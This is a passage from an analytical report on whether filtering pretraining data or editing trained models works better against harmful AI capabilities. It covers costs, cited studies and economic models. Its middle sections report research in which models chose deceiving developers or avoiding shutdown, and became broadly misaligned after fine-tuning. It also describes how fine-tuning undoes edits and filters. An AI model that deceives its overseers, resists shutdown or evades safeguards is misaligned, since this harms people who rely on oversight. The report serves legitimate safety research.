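The strongest filter, which used keywords alone, removed about 34.5 million documents in the main phase of training. A larger share of these were probably harmless than in the test sets, where more than a third of the documents were hazardous. The model trained with this filter scored 43.2% on the general exam MMLU, compared with 44.9% without filtering. Using a classifier to recover harmless documents in the last phase raised the score to 44.8%. The strongest filter also takes the least compute to run, and the extra compute for a classifier mostly helps to keep the model useful.

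Document filtering can also make later training harder. Rathi and Radford tried to teach their models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model trained with token removal learned the distinction well and refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. A developer that filters documents might have to spend more on refusal training afterwards.

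Both editing and filtering require expensive expert time. Each needs an exam like WMDP, which cost more than $200,000, and examples of the unwanted material. O'Brien and colleagues started with papers that experts had already selected for WMDP. These covered little besides scientific writing, so the team had language models rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and label about 75,000 web documents.

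The biggest practical drawback of filtering may be slow trial and error, since testing each new version of a filter requires a training run, while the effects of an edit can be seen within hours. O'Brien and colleagues' contract for all their pretraining runs cost $476,000, and they stopped improving the unfiltered model early to use the rest of their computing budget for comparing filters.

Smaller trial models would be cheaper, but testing them may reveal too little. When Rathi and Radford gave exams to models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights, even the unfiltered ones scored too low for the exams to show whether filtering had worked.

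### Falling prices for labels

Labelling with language models is getting cheaper quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a hard science exam was $0.30 per question in January 2025, and in less than 18 months it fell to $0.0004. Estimates depend a lot on the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the yearly fall was about 25-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only 3-fold on another.

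The price decline also slows with time. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate is probably the better guide for sorting documents by subject, because models have been able to do that for years.

Suppose running a language model costs 10 cents per million tokens. Using it to label all 550 billion tokens of O'Brien and colleagues' training text would cost $55,000, compared with about $31,000 for the training run itself at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. If the price of labelling fell 4.7-fold in a year, the same job would cost about $11,700. If it fell 13-fold, the job would cost about $4,200. Chen and colleagues decided in 2025 that running a large model over their whole training set would cost too much, but this could soon become affordable, at least for training sets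 of around 550 billion tokens.

Falling model prices don't reduce what experts charge, and they may not solve the hardest labelling problems. Rathi and Radford used labellers far more capable than the models they trained, and they warn that such a gap becomes harder to find as the trained models improve. A developer at the frontier might need its best model as a labeller, and would then pay the higher price of new capabilities.

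### When does a filter pay for itself?

The table brings together the computing costs. Figures marked "est." are rough estimates from published settings.

| Cost | Stable Diffusion | O'Brien and colleagues | When the developer pays again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering before a planned run | No separate figure | 130 (est.) to 2,880 GPU-hours | New data or a new subject |
| Training | 200,000 GPU-hours, about 33 days | 15,632 GPU-hours, about 5 days | Every new model |
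| Filtering and retraining after a late discovery | At least 200,000 GPU-hours | About 15,800 to 18,500 GPU-hours | Every problem that calls for retraining |
| One attempt at an edit, without tests | 1 to 2 GPU-hours (est.) | 4 GPU-hours (est.) | Every new problem or model version |

Suppose a developer plans one run like O'Brien and colleagues' and expects to release several versions of the model, each of which would need its own edit for hazardous biology. The GPU-hours for filtering and training come from the table, and the other assumptions are illustrative:

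- A GPU-hour costs $2 and an hour of staff time costs $100.
- Filtering takes 2,880 GPU-hours and 200 hours of staff time, or $25,760 in total.
- Each edit takes 100 GPU-hours, including failed attempts and tests, and 40 hours of staff time. That comes to $4,200.
- Both approaches use the same exam and example documents, so these costs cancel out.

If the developer filters before the run, the filter becomes cheaper than n edits when

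4,200n > 25,760,

which happens at the seventh edit. If it discovers the problem only after the run, it also has to pay $31,264 to train the model again. Filtering then costs $57,024 and becomes cheaper only at the fourteenth edit. The real threshold would be higher, because the developer would also have to repeat any fine-tuning and testing it had already done.

Most of the filter's cost in this example is staff time, so even an efficient filter that used 130 GPU-hours would lower the first threshold only from seven edits to five. The developer's uncertainty about whether the edits will be needed matters more. If the chance that the model will need any of them is only one in four, their expected cost falls by three quarters, and filtering in advance doesn't pay off until 25 edits. The calculation is also based on edits and filters being equally effective, which is a poor assumption if outsiders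 can fine-tune the model.

If the model were ten times as large but trained on the same amount of text, the filter would cost the same, while each edit would cost $6,000 and retraining about $313,000. Filtering in advance would become cheaper than editing at the fifth edit. Filtering and retraining after a late discovery would become cheaper only at the 57th.

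## Which harmful capabilities can be fixed after training?

Bad habits are usually easier to fix after training than dangerous knowledge. In one experiment, 35 steps of further training almost eliminated a chatbot's broad misbehaviour, and in a similar experiment, the repair mostly held in ordinary use. Filtering training data seems much less useful against habits than against knowledge. But several experiments got more lasting results by adding examples of good behaviour to the pretraining data, so later training isn't always the best remedy.

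### The hypothesis about knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success in filtering out hazardous biology differed from the results of two other studies. In those studies, models trained on data filtered to remove toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to prompt into misbehaving than unfiltered models. When O'Brien and colleagues tested some of the filtered models, those models weren't consistently better at resisting fine-tuning either.

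They suggested that the difference depends on what the developer wants to remove. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model learns it from a small share of its training documents, so removing those documents leaves a real gap in its knowledge. A propensity, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise knowledge. A model may even need to see some bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. If so, developers should filter out dangerous knowledge but rely mainly on later training to correct propensities.

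They offered this as speculation to reconcile existing results and did not test it by filtering both kinds of material from otherwise identical models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

### What happens without toxic text

In *Safety Pretraining*, one of the two conflicting studies, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. Every model then received similar chat training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and almost all of them refused reliably afterwards. Differences appeared only after benign fine-tuning on school maths problems. The model pretrained on unfiltered text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one pretrained only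 on text scored 0 complied with 43.8%.

The gap is only five points, and such a strict filter also discards a lot of ordinary writing, so the missing toxic text may not be the whole cause. But the filter didn't help. By contrast, adding mildly harmful text rewritten with explanations of its context lowered compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding short moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%.

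They also tried marking harmful passages with a special tag, so that a program could steer the model away from text likely to contain the tag. After the maths fine-tuning, compliance was about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining data and about 30% when they were only in the later chat training. This is some evidence against the second half of the hypothesis, because the maths fine-tuning weakened the restraint that models had learned late.

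The other study is *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by Li, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the WMDP exam. They trained models with about 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

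The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts, with the error in predicting ordinary text in brackets. Lower is better for both.

| Later treatment | Clean pretraining data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| DPO | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
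| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but also made its toxicity easier to remove. Li and colleagues explain this through the way networks store concepts. A network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept,

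max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity overlaps with sarcasm by 0.8, pushing the activations 5 units away from toxicity also moves them 4 units along the direction for sarcasm. With an overlap of 0.2, it moves them only 1 unit. In a tiny artificial network, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. A model that has seen more toxic text may likewise represent toxicity more separately, which would let developers suppress it with less damage to everything else.

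The benefit depends heavily on the treatment. Ordinary fine-tuning gained less than two points from the toxic data. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity but raised prediction error from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the model gave the correct next token a little over half its former probability on average. Weak steering is more practical, though its advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts (20.1 against 24.8). Steering became less effective again when 4chan text made up more than about 10% of the training data.

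Deliberately adding toxic text to the training data seems a poor idea for an open-weight model, because anyone running it can leave out the steering and get a more toxic model. But filtering out toxic text has a social drawback too. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested filters that developers use to reduce harmful content and found that the filters also made groups vulnerable to discrimination more underrepresented in the data.

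### Can a model refuse what it never learned?

If models need to know about bad behaviour to avoid it, teaching a model to refuse medical questions might be hard when it has never read about medicine. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning each of their largest filtered models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer everything else normally. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

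Token removal doubled the rate of correct refusals compared with no filtering, while the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Masking, which leaves the medical words visible, led to slightly fewer correct refusals than no filtering.

One explanation is that a model can refuse questions about a subject missing from its training data just by distinguishing material it has trained on from material it hasn't. Judging toxicity is harder because toxic remarks mostly use ordinary words, which the model has seen in harmless contexts. Filtering the training data can therefore make it easier for a model to refuse questions about a subject like medicine but harder for it to recognise an insult.

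This doesn't fully explain why document filtering failed, since that model was also trained without most medical writing. The medical words left in other documents may have made familiar and unfamiliar text harder to tell apart.

The explanation also implies that filtered models should be worse at distinguishing topics within the filtered domain, which Rathi and Radford confirmed. Simple classifiers applied to the filtered models' activations could separate medical from non-medical text about as well as in the unfiltered model, but were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer that filters out all of virology may therefore be able to teach the model to refuse virology questions, but would struggle to teach it to refuse questions about weapons while answering those about vaccines.

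### Adding examples of good behaviour

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a case in *Alignment Pretraining* in which filtering did improve a propensity. They gave models thousands of scenarios in which an AI assistant chooses between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The baseline model, the unfiltered one from O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment, chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. A matching model trained without most discussion of AI, which made up about 9% of the text, chose it 31% of the time.

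Adding text worked much better. The researchers had language models write millions of documents in which AI systems face such choices and behave well. When these made up about 1% of the training text, the rate of misaligned choices fell to 9%. The researchers designed the documents to match the test scenarios, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios without matching documents. The advantage remained after both models received the same chat training. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

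Most of this benefit didn't require a new pretraining run. In one version, Tice and colleagues took a finished model and trained it on another 1 billion tokens, half of them from the new documents. After chat training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen such documents throughout pretraining. The extra tokens were only about 0.2% of the original 550 billion, so the compute needed was closer to that of a post-hoc edit than to that of retraining.

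Choosing between two written options is a weak test of what a model would do in a real task. The added documents also lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 points. Late additions may also be less durable. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety material entered pretraining and then fine-tuned the models on maths. When generating text normally, models that had received the material from the start or from 20% of the way through resisted harmful requests better than those that received it later.

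### Repairing broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a chatbot on a narrow task can make it misbehave in many other contexts, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. It then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps of four secure-code examples each, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. Correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced them to 0.5% in the same number of steps. However, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to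 write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps.

The researchers propose that pretraining on many people's writing teaches a model many personas, some of them malicious. Training on bad code then strengthens the malicious ones, because they make bad code more likely. The researchers found a feature in the model's activations, which they named the "toxic persona", that separated misaligned models from normal ones. If they are right, the bad training mostly strengthened personas the model already had, and a little good training could weaken them again.

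The repair seems incomplete, though. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The resulting model looked almost perfectly normal on standard questions. When they put the same questions in a format resembling the coding data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned (about ten in 2,400), while the original model gave none. That rate is low, but a popular chatbot answers millions of questions, and the standard test would have missed nearly all of the misaligned answers.

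The repair also doesn't protect a model against more bad training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 14 billion weights alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples restored good behaviour, and at first the repaired model seemed immune to a second round of harmful advice. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the repaired model could become misaligned again.

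Whether a repair returns a model to an earlier state may matter more than how long the repair lasts. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models return quickly to their earlier state when later training reverses a round of fine-tuning, however long that round lasted. This happened both when the first round had made the model safer and when it had made it misaligned. Undoing a recent fault would then be easy because the model already tends to return to its earlier state. Restraint that pretraining never gave the model would be harder to make last, which fits what Maini and colleagues saw after the maths problems.

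The retraining method also affects how much safety is restored. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that retraining only partly restored safety and often made models slightly less useful. DPO generally restored the most safety, but it also made models less useful.

### A closed chatbot with a bad habit

Suppose a company fine-tunes its closed chatbot to discuss investments and finds that it now gives reckless advice on many subjects. Training it further on a few hundred good answers would probably correct its behavior in most ordinary conversations within hours. The company should also test the chatbot on prompts that resemble the faulty training data, where the reckless advice is most likely to persist.

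The small fine-tuning dataset is cheap to filter and worth filtering thoroughly, whereas filtering the pretraining data would be expensive and might not help. Diluting bad examples with good ones isn't enough. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions in the coding format, but to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. Even 5% insecure code left some hidden misbehaviour. If the company still has the model from before the faulty fine-tuning, fine-tuning it again on clean data may be safer than repairing the faulty model. Stopping fine-tuning earlier can also help. In an example from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model had learned its coding task by step 8 but became misaligned only later, by step 40.

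The main remaining risks are rare misbehaviour in unusual contexts and whatever changes customers make if the company lets them fine-tune the model. The company can watch for both and repair the model again.

Developers may also combine the approaches from the start. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal data out of the pretraining text. The developers also trained one copy of the model on safety data and another for general ability, then distilled both into the final model. They plan to add filters for individual harms later.

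### An open-weight model with rare technical knowledge

For an open-weight model that knows hazardous laboratory techniques, the hypothesis holds up well. Editing the model can lower its exam scores to near chance, but training it on a handful of examples may restore them. Filtering the training data leaves much less knowledge to restore, though people with suitable documents and a modest budget can still teach the model the subject or put the information in its prompt. Refusal training adds little protection here because further training can remove it.

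Much of this knowledge is dual-use. The same virology can help someone design a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous, so no classifier can sort the documents by the reader's intentions. Filtering them out takes the knowledge away from everyone who uses the model.

One proposal is to give trusted users access to more capabilities than the public. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a separate database for approved users, while Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered model and approved users a fully capable one. The database would be easier to update, and the developer could cut off access at any time without changing the model. The fully capable model might use the knowledge more fluently because it would have learned the subject in training, but anyone who stole its weights would get that knowledge too.

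Rathi and Radford expect that training the filtered model on the removed text would be affordable for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. This difference in cost depends mostly on the attacker not having the text. If the documents are easy to collect, an attacker can also undo the filter cheaply by training on them.

Neither proposal works if the developer publishes the fuller model, since it can't control who downloads it. The developer could instead publish the filtered weights and keep the fuller model on its own servers. Vaccine researchers would then depend on the developer for access, and someone would have to decide which researchers to trust.

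### An image model that combines two permitted concepts

An image model's ability to combine two permitted concepts into a forbidden picture fits neither half of the hypothesis, because it is more than a habit but doesn't come from a few rare documents. Filtering the training data can prevent it only by removing one of the two concepts.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured how often an image model still produces unsafe pictures after its training data is filtered for unsafe pictures in general. They trained the same model on datasets of about 8 million pictures, of which 0% to 9.6% were unsafe, then tested each version with 10,000 prompts, most of them written to elicit unsafe content. Unsafe pictures made up 26.4% of the output when 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, and 16.6% when the training data contained none that their classifier had flagged.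 Removing every picture that any of four classifiers flagged only lowered the figure to 13.6%. The researchers attribute part of the remainder to the model's ability to combine harmless things into unsafe ones.

One advantage of an edit here is that a developer can aim it at the forbidden combination without removing either component. The safety fine-tuning of FLUX.2 worked roughly like this and removed most of the vulnerabilities that testers found in models already trained on filtered data. It is less clear whether such an edit would survive fine-tuning by users.

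Benign fine-tuning may also weaken the effect of filtering. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on only safe photographs, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points. Some of this increase may come from the switch to real pictures, since they had used AI-generated ones for the main training. A model trained from the start on real pictures, with none flagged as unsafe, produced 23.1% unsafe output. A closed service therefore still needs to check the pictures its model generates, and anyone who trains an open-weight model further could make it less safe.

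### A harm nobody foresaw before training

A training-data filter can't target a harm nobody has thought of, though a broad filter may remove the relevant material by luck. Once someone discovers the harm, an edit is the only quick way to change the weights, and how well it works depends on the kind of harm. A few dozen training steps may remove a strange new habit. If the model has dangerous knowledge, an edit will probably only hide it, but that may be enough for a closed model until the developer can train a successor on filtered data.

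Adding good examples could offer some protection in advance, since the improvement Tice and colleagues measured extended to scenarios they had written no documents for. But adding them didn't prevent emergent misalignment when they tested for that, so the protection isn't general.

Earlier detection would also help. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the usual test still found no misaligned answers. However, the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and an unexpected harm might not activate any feature that a developer is watching. Late discovery is a bigger problem for open models, because even a perfect edit removes the harm only from copies that people choose to replace.

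## Does cheap patching weaken the reasons to curate?

Cheap repair probably weakens the reasons to curate data, because a developer that can repair a finished model for a few thousand dollars may be tempted to train on everything it can collect and fix whatever problems people notice later. But the price of an edit matters much less than how well the edit works and how much of the damage the developer pays for when it fails. No study seems to have measured whether cheap editing leads developers to curate less, so the nearest evidence comes from economists' work on software patches.

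### What is curation worth to a developer?

The earlier break-even calculation assumed that edits and filters are equally effective, but a simple model can drop that assumption. Suppose that curating the data against some harm costs C, and that without curation the harm appears in the finished model with probability p. If the harm appears, an edit costs E and fails with probability a, in which case the developer loses L. When the harm would have appeared without curation, curation fails to prevent it with probability b, and the developer also loses L.

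Waiting and editing has an expected cost of p(E + aL), while curating has an expected cost of C + pbL. Curating is therefore cheaper if

C < p(E + (a − b)L).

The right-hand side is the most the developer should pay for curation. As an example with invented numbers, let p = 0.5, E = $10,000, a = 0.4, b = 0.1 and L = $10 million. Curation is then worth up to 0.5 × ($10,000 + 0.3 × $10 million), or about $1.5 million. Each row of the table makes one change to this example.

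| Change to the example | Most the developer should pay for curation |
|---|---|
| No change | $1,505,000 |
| The edit is free | $1,500,000 |
| The edit costs $100,000 | $1,550,000 |
| The developer bears a tenth of the loss | $155,000 |
| Edits fail as rarely as curation (a = 0.1) | $5,000 |
| The developer notices only half of the problems in time | $3,002,500 |

Making the edit free lowers the value of curation by $5,000, while cutting the developer's share of the loss to a tenth lowers it by $1.35 million, or 270 times as much. Real numbers would differ, but the price of the edit will matter little whenever a failure costs far more.

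A developer could easily bear only a small share of the loss from a biological attack. Most victims would not be the developer's customers, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. If an attack did $100 billion of damage and the company went bankrupt after paying $10 billion, it would bear a tenth of the loss.

The share changes the decision only if curation costs between $155,000 and $1.5 million. Sorting the data before a planned run can cost less than $155,000, and retraining a large model often costs more than $1.5 million. Indirect costs, such as sales lost because a filtered model knows less biology, are the most likely to fall within the range.

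The failure rate of edits, a, also matters a great deal. A developer that tests an edit only with ordinary prompts may think a is 0.1 when it is 0.4. It would then refuse to pay more than $5,000 for curation that is worth $1.5 million. This mistake is easy to make with unlearning, which can lower exam scores to chance while leaving the knowledge in the weights.

The last row covers problems that nobody notices in time to edit the model. If the developer misses half of all problems, it makes half as many edits, but the chance that a problem leads to a loss rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Fixing problems as people notice them therefore works only to the extent that they notice them in time.

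The formula also assumes that a developer who curates never edits. If it edits whatever the filter misses, and those edits fail at the usual rate, curation is worth

p(1 − b)(E + aL),

or about $1.8 million in the example. If edits didn't exist at all, curation would be worth p(1 − b)L, or $4.5 million. Edits that work 60% of the time therefore remove about 60% of the reason to curate. So the worry is justified in this model, but developers have less reason to curate because edits often work, and would still have less reason if edits were expensive.

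For open-weight models, both failure rates are higher because outsiders can fine-tune the model. If a were 0.9 and b were 0.6, the gap would still be 0.3 and curation would be worth as much as before. But if attackers can easily get the missing documents, both rates may be close to 1. The formula then gives little reason to curate, and the developer has to consider whether to release the model.

### Selling software first and fixing it later

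Software companies have faced a similar choice for decades. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) modelled a company that decides when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. A patch costs about the same to write however many customers install it. A $50,000 patch costs $50 per copy with 1,000 customers but 5 cents with a million. A company that expects a large market therefore has a reason to release a program early, with more bugs, and patch it later. Investing in patches also lets the company enter the market sooner.

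The version of *Sell First, Fix Later* published in 2006 compares a software monopolist with a monopolist that sells physical goods and has similar costs. The software company releases a buggier product but invests more in support afterwards. This looks like the behaviour that critics of easy edits fear.

In the same model, however, the software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because the company can't charge users for everything they gain from having the product sooner. An earlier release with more bugs can therefore be good for users, as long as a patch can fix the bugs.

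AI companies compete, so the 2003 paper's extension to two rival companies may be more relevant. In that model, the company whose product offers customers more value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but it spends more on patching them.

A closed AI model is more like software that runs on the seller's own servers. In *Patching the Cloud*, a later economic model of this case, the seller bears more of the cost of defects than a company whose customers run the software themselves. It still does best by releasing earlier with more defects and patching a smaller proportion of them, and it makes a larger profit.

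In the simple model, a larger share of the loss can only make curation more attractive, because the release date and revenue are fixed. But when the developer can also choose when to release, bearing more of the loss doesn't guarantee more care. These results are all theoretical and concern sellers who patch ordinary defects.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Patching a model differs most from patching software in who wants the repair. A security hole in a browser mostly harms its users, so they have a reason to install the patch. But if an open-weight model can help someone make a weapon, the people most interested in that ability have a strong reason to keep the old version, and the developer can't recall or repair their copies.

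Software patches miss some copies of faulty code even when users want the patches. *The Attack of the Clones* examined how 8.4 million computers received patches for 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular Windows programs. A computer may have several copies of the same faulty code, and its owner may patch only one of them. Installing an old program later can also bring back a vulnerability that the owner had patched. Such owners typically believe they are safe. Old copies of an open model cause the same problem, and some people keep them on purpose.

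*Incentivizing Deep Fixes* distinguishes a deep fix, which corrects the root cause of a bug, from a shallow fix, which suppresses the symptoms and may let related bugs appear soon after. Most edits to language models look like shallow fixes. If ten training examples can restore a model's knowledge of a whole subject, the edit meant to remove that knowledge left the root cause in place.

A shallow fix is sometimes a reasonable choice. *Incentivizing Deep Fixes* is about how to reward deep fixes where the harm to users justifies the extra work, which implies that some bugs don't justify it. Similarly, a short round of fine-tuning can correct many of a chatbot's bad habits well enough. Trouble arises when the developer uses the same quick repair for dangerous knowledge and counts both problems as solved.

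### What developers do and disclose

Developers still do some curation rather than relying entirely on editing trained models. Rathi and Radford say that current methods for reducing unwanted abilities are mostly applied after training, but they also report that most leading companies do some basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. It's much harder to find out how thorough that filtering is.

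In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI used filters from its earlier model GPT-4o to remove harmful material from the pretraining data, especially material on hazardous biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

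Reusing a filter makes the decision to curate much easier, because the developer has already paid for the expensive parts. Retraining, however, is expensive. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train, or $4.2 million at $2 an hour. In the invented example, filtering would be worth doing before such a run, but even a developer that bore the full loss wouldn't repeat the run to add a filter.

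OpenAI couldn't add protections after release, so it first adversarially fine-tuned the larger model in biology and cybersecurity. Its internal safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned versions still fell short of the company's threshold for high capability. This test is a good way to estimate the worst case, but without a matching unfiltered model, it's hard to tell how much the filters helped.

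OpenAI also tested whether the release would advance what open models can do in biology, and concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. In the simple model, this argument implies a lower L, since one more capable model adds little harm when similar ones are already public. The reasoning is fair for a single release. But if every developer reasons this way, none has much reason to curate, even if everyone would have been safer had they all curated.

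For closed models, OpenAI has long put more weight on later safeguards. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the company said that most of its effective testing and protection came after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. As what it called an additional layer of defence, it still used classifiers to filter out child abuse material, hateful and violent content, and information about weapons.

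Disclosures about newer models are vaguer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, all filtered for "quality and safety". OpenAI says its measures for removing illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. It doesn't say how much it removed. The summary also covers later releases in the model's life cycle, so readers can't tell from it whether curation changed between releases.

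OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes addressing the risks of the model's cybersecurity skills by training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably, adding protections against misuse and monitoring for unauthorised activity. OpenAI also planned to give only a group of testers access to the most advanced skills at first. None of these measures requires the model to lack the skills.

Anthropic sells access in a similar way. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable is available to everyone, and separate classifiers block its use for high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* for the two models (June 2026) covers data filtering in one sentence, which mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification".

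Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so dangerous ability remained whatever the company had filtered out of the training data. Anthropic has kept the arrangement for its newer models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one underlying model for both, and organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos.

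These examples suggest that at companies with closed models, the main alternative to curation is controlling who can use the model and for what, rather than editing the weights. Such control can work well while the weights stay private. But like an easy edit, it tempts developers to train on dangerous material and rely on later safeguards to contain the result.

The disclosures also help explain why it is hard to measure how easier editing affects curation. A researcher would need to know how much data each developer removed, why, and how that changed as editing got easier. Companies mostly publish the kinds of filter they use, and the same description could fit a careful virology filter or a keyword list that catches almost nothing.

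### Pledges about pictures of children

Companies have made their clearest promises about training data in the area of child safety. Creţu and colleagues report that Thorn, All Tech Is Human and other organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two. OpenAI, Meta, Google and many other companies have pledged to follow these recommendations.

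The companies made these pledges before anyone had tested whether filtering images of children out of the training data would work. Creţu and colleagues suggest a standard for open models: adapting the model to produce the forbidden pictures should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. None of the filters they tested came close to meeting it.

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) makes a narrower promise. The company says it avoids child sexual abuse material in its training data, filters out what it finds, and reports users who try to upload it. This is easier to define than keeping all pictures of children apart from adult content, but it doesn't address a model combining what it learns from each.

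Easy edits shouldn't weaken the promise to remove abuse material. Possessing such pictures is a crime in most countries, and training on them uses a record of a real child's abuse. Editing the model later can't undo either wrong. The wider promise to separate children from adult content is more vulnerable, because its main purpose is to change what the model can draw. A developer could argue that an edit that stops the model from combining the two achieves the same result while keeping more useful data.

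### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, in the format set by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers must describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and what they did to find and remove illegal content, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

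The duty began in August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to check compliance and order corrections. The Commission won't audit the content of the data but can act on complaints and formal alerts.

This gives developers a reason to remove illegal material, but a paper on dangerous viruses is usually legal. A company could therefore fill in the whole form truthfully without filtering out any hazardous biology.

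The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets a higher standard for the most capable models. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, lists filtering the training data as one possible measure, along with others such as refusal training and monitoring. Under the chapter, the chosen measures should also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the company releases the model. A developer can still choose to edit, but if it releases the model's weights, it would struggle to justify relying on an edit that fine-tuning on a few examples can undo.

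California's AB 2013 also requires disclosures about training data. The essay *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticizes the law for requiring details such as when a developer began using each dataset, but not whether the data contain abuse material or information about biological weapons, or how the developer filtered the data. If the criticism is right, the law does little to reward careful curation.

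Privacy and copyright law could create a stronger reason to curate if an edit doesn't count as deletion. Deleting a person's data from the stored dataset doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. An edit may stop the model from repeating the data, but often leaves some trace of it in the weights.

Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the pictures it had trained on. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither settled whether an edit would satisfy a duty to delete. Under the Munich court's reasoning, an edit that only hides the lyrics might leave the copy in place.

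Regulators have sometimes required developers to delete a model rather than edit it. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. A developer that risks losing a whole model, and the money spent training it, has a strong reason to check its data first.

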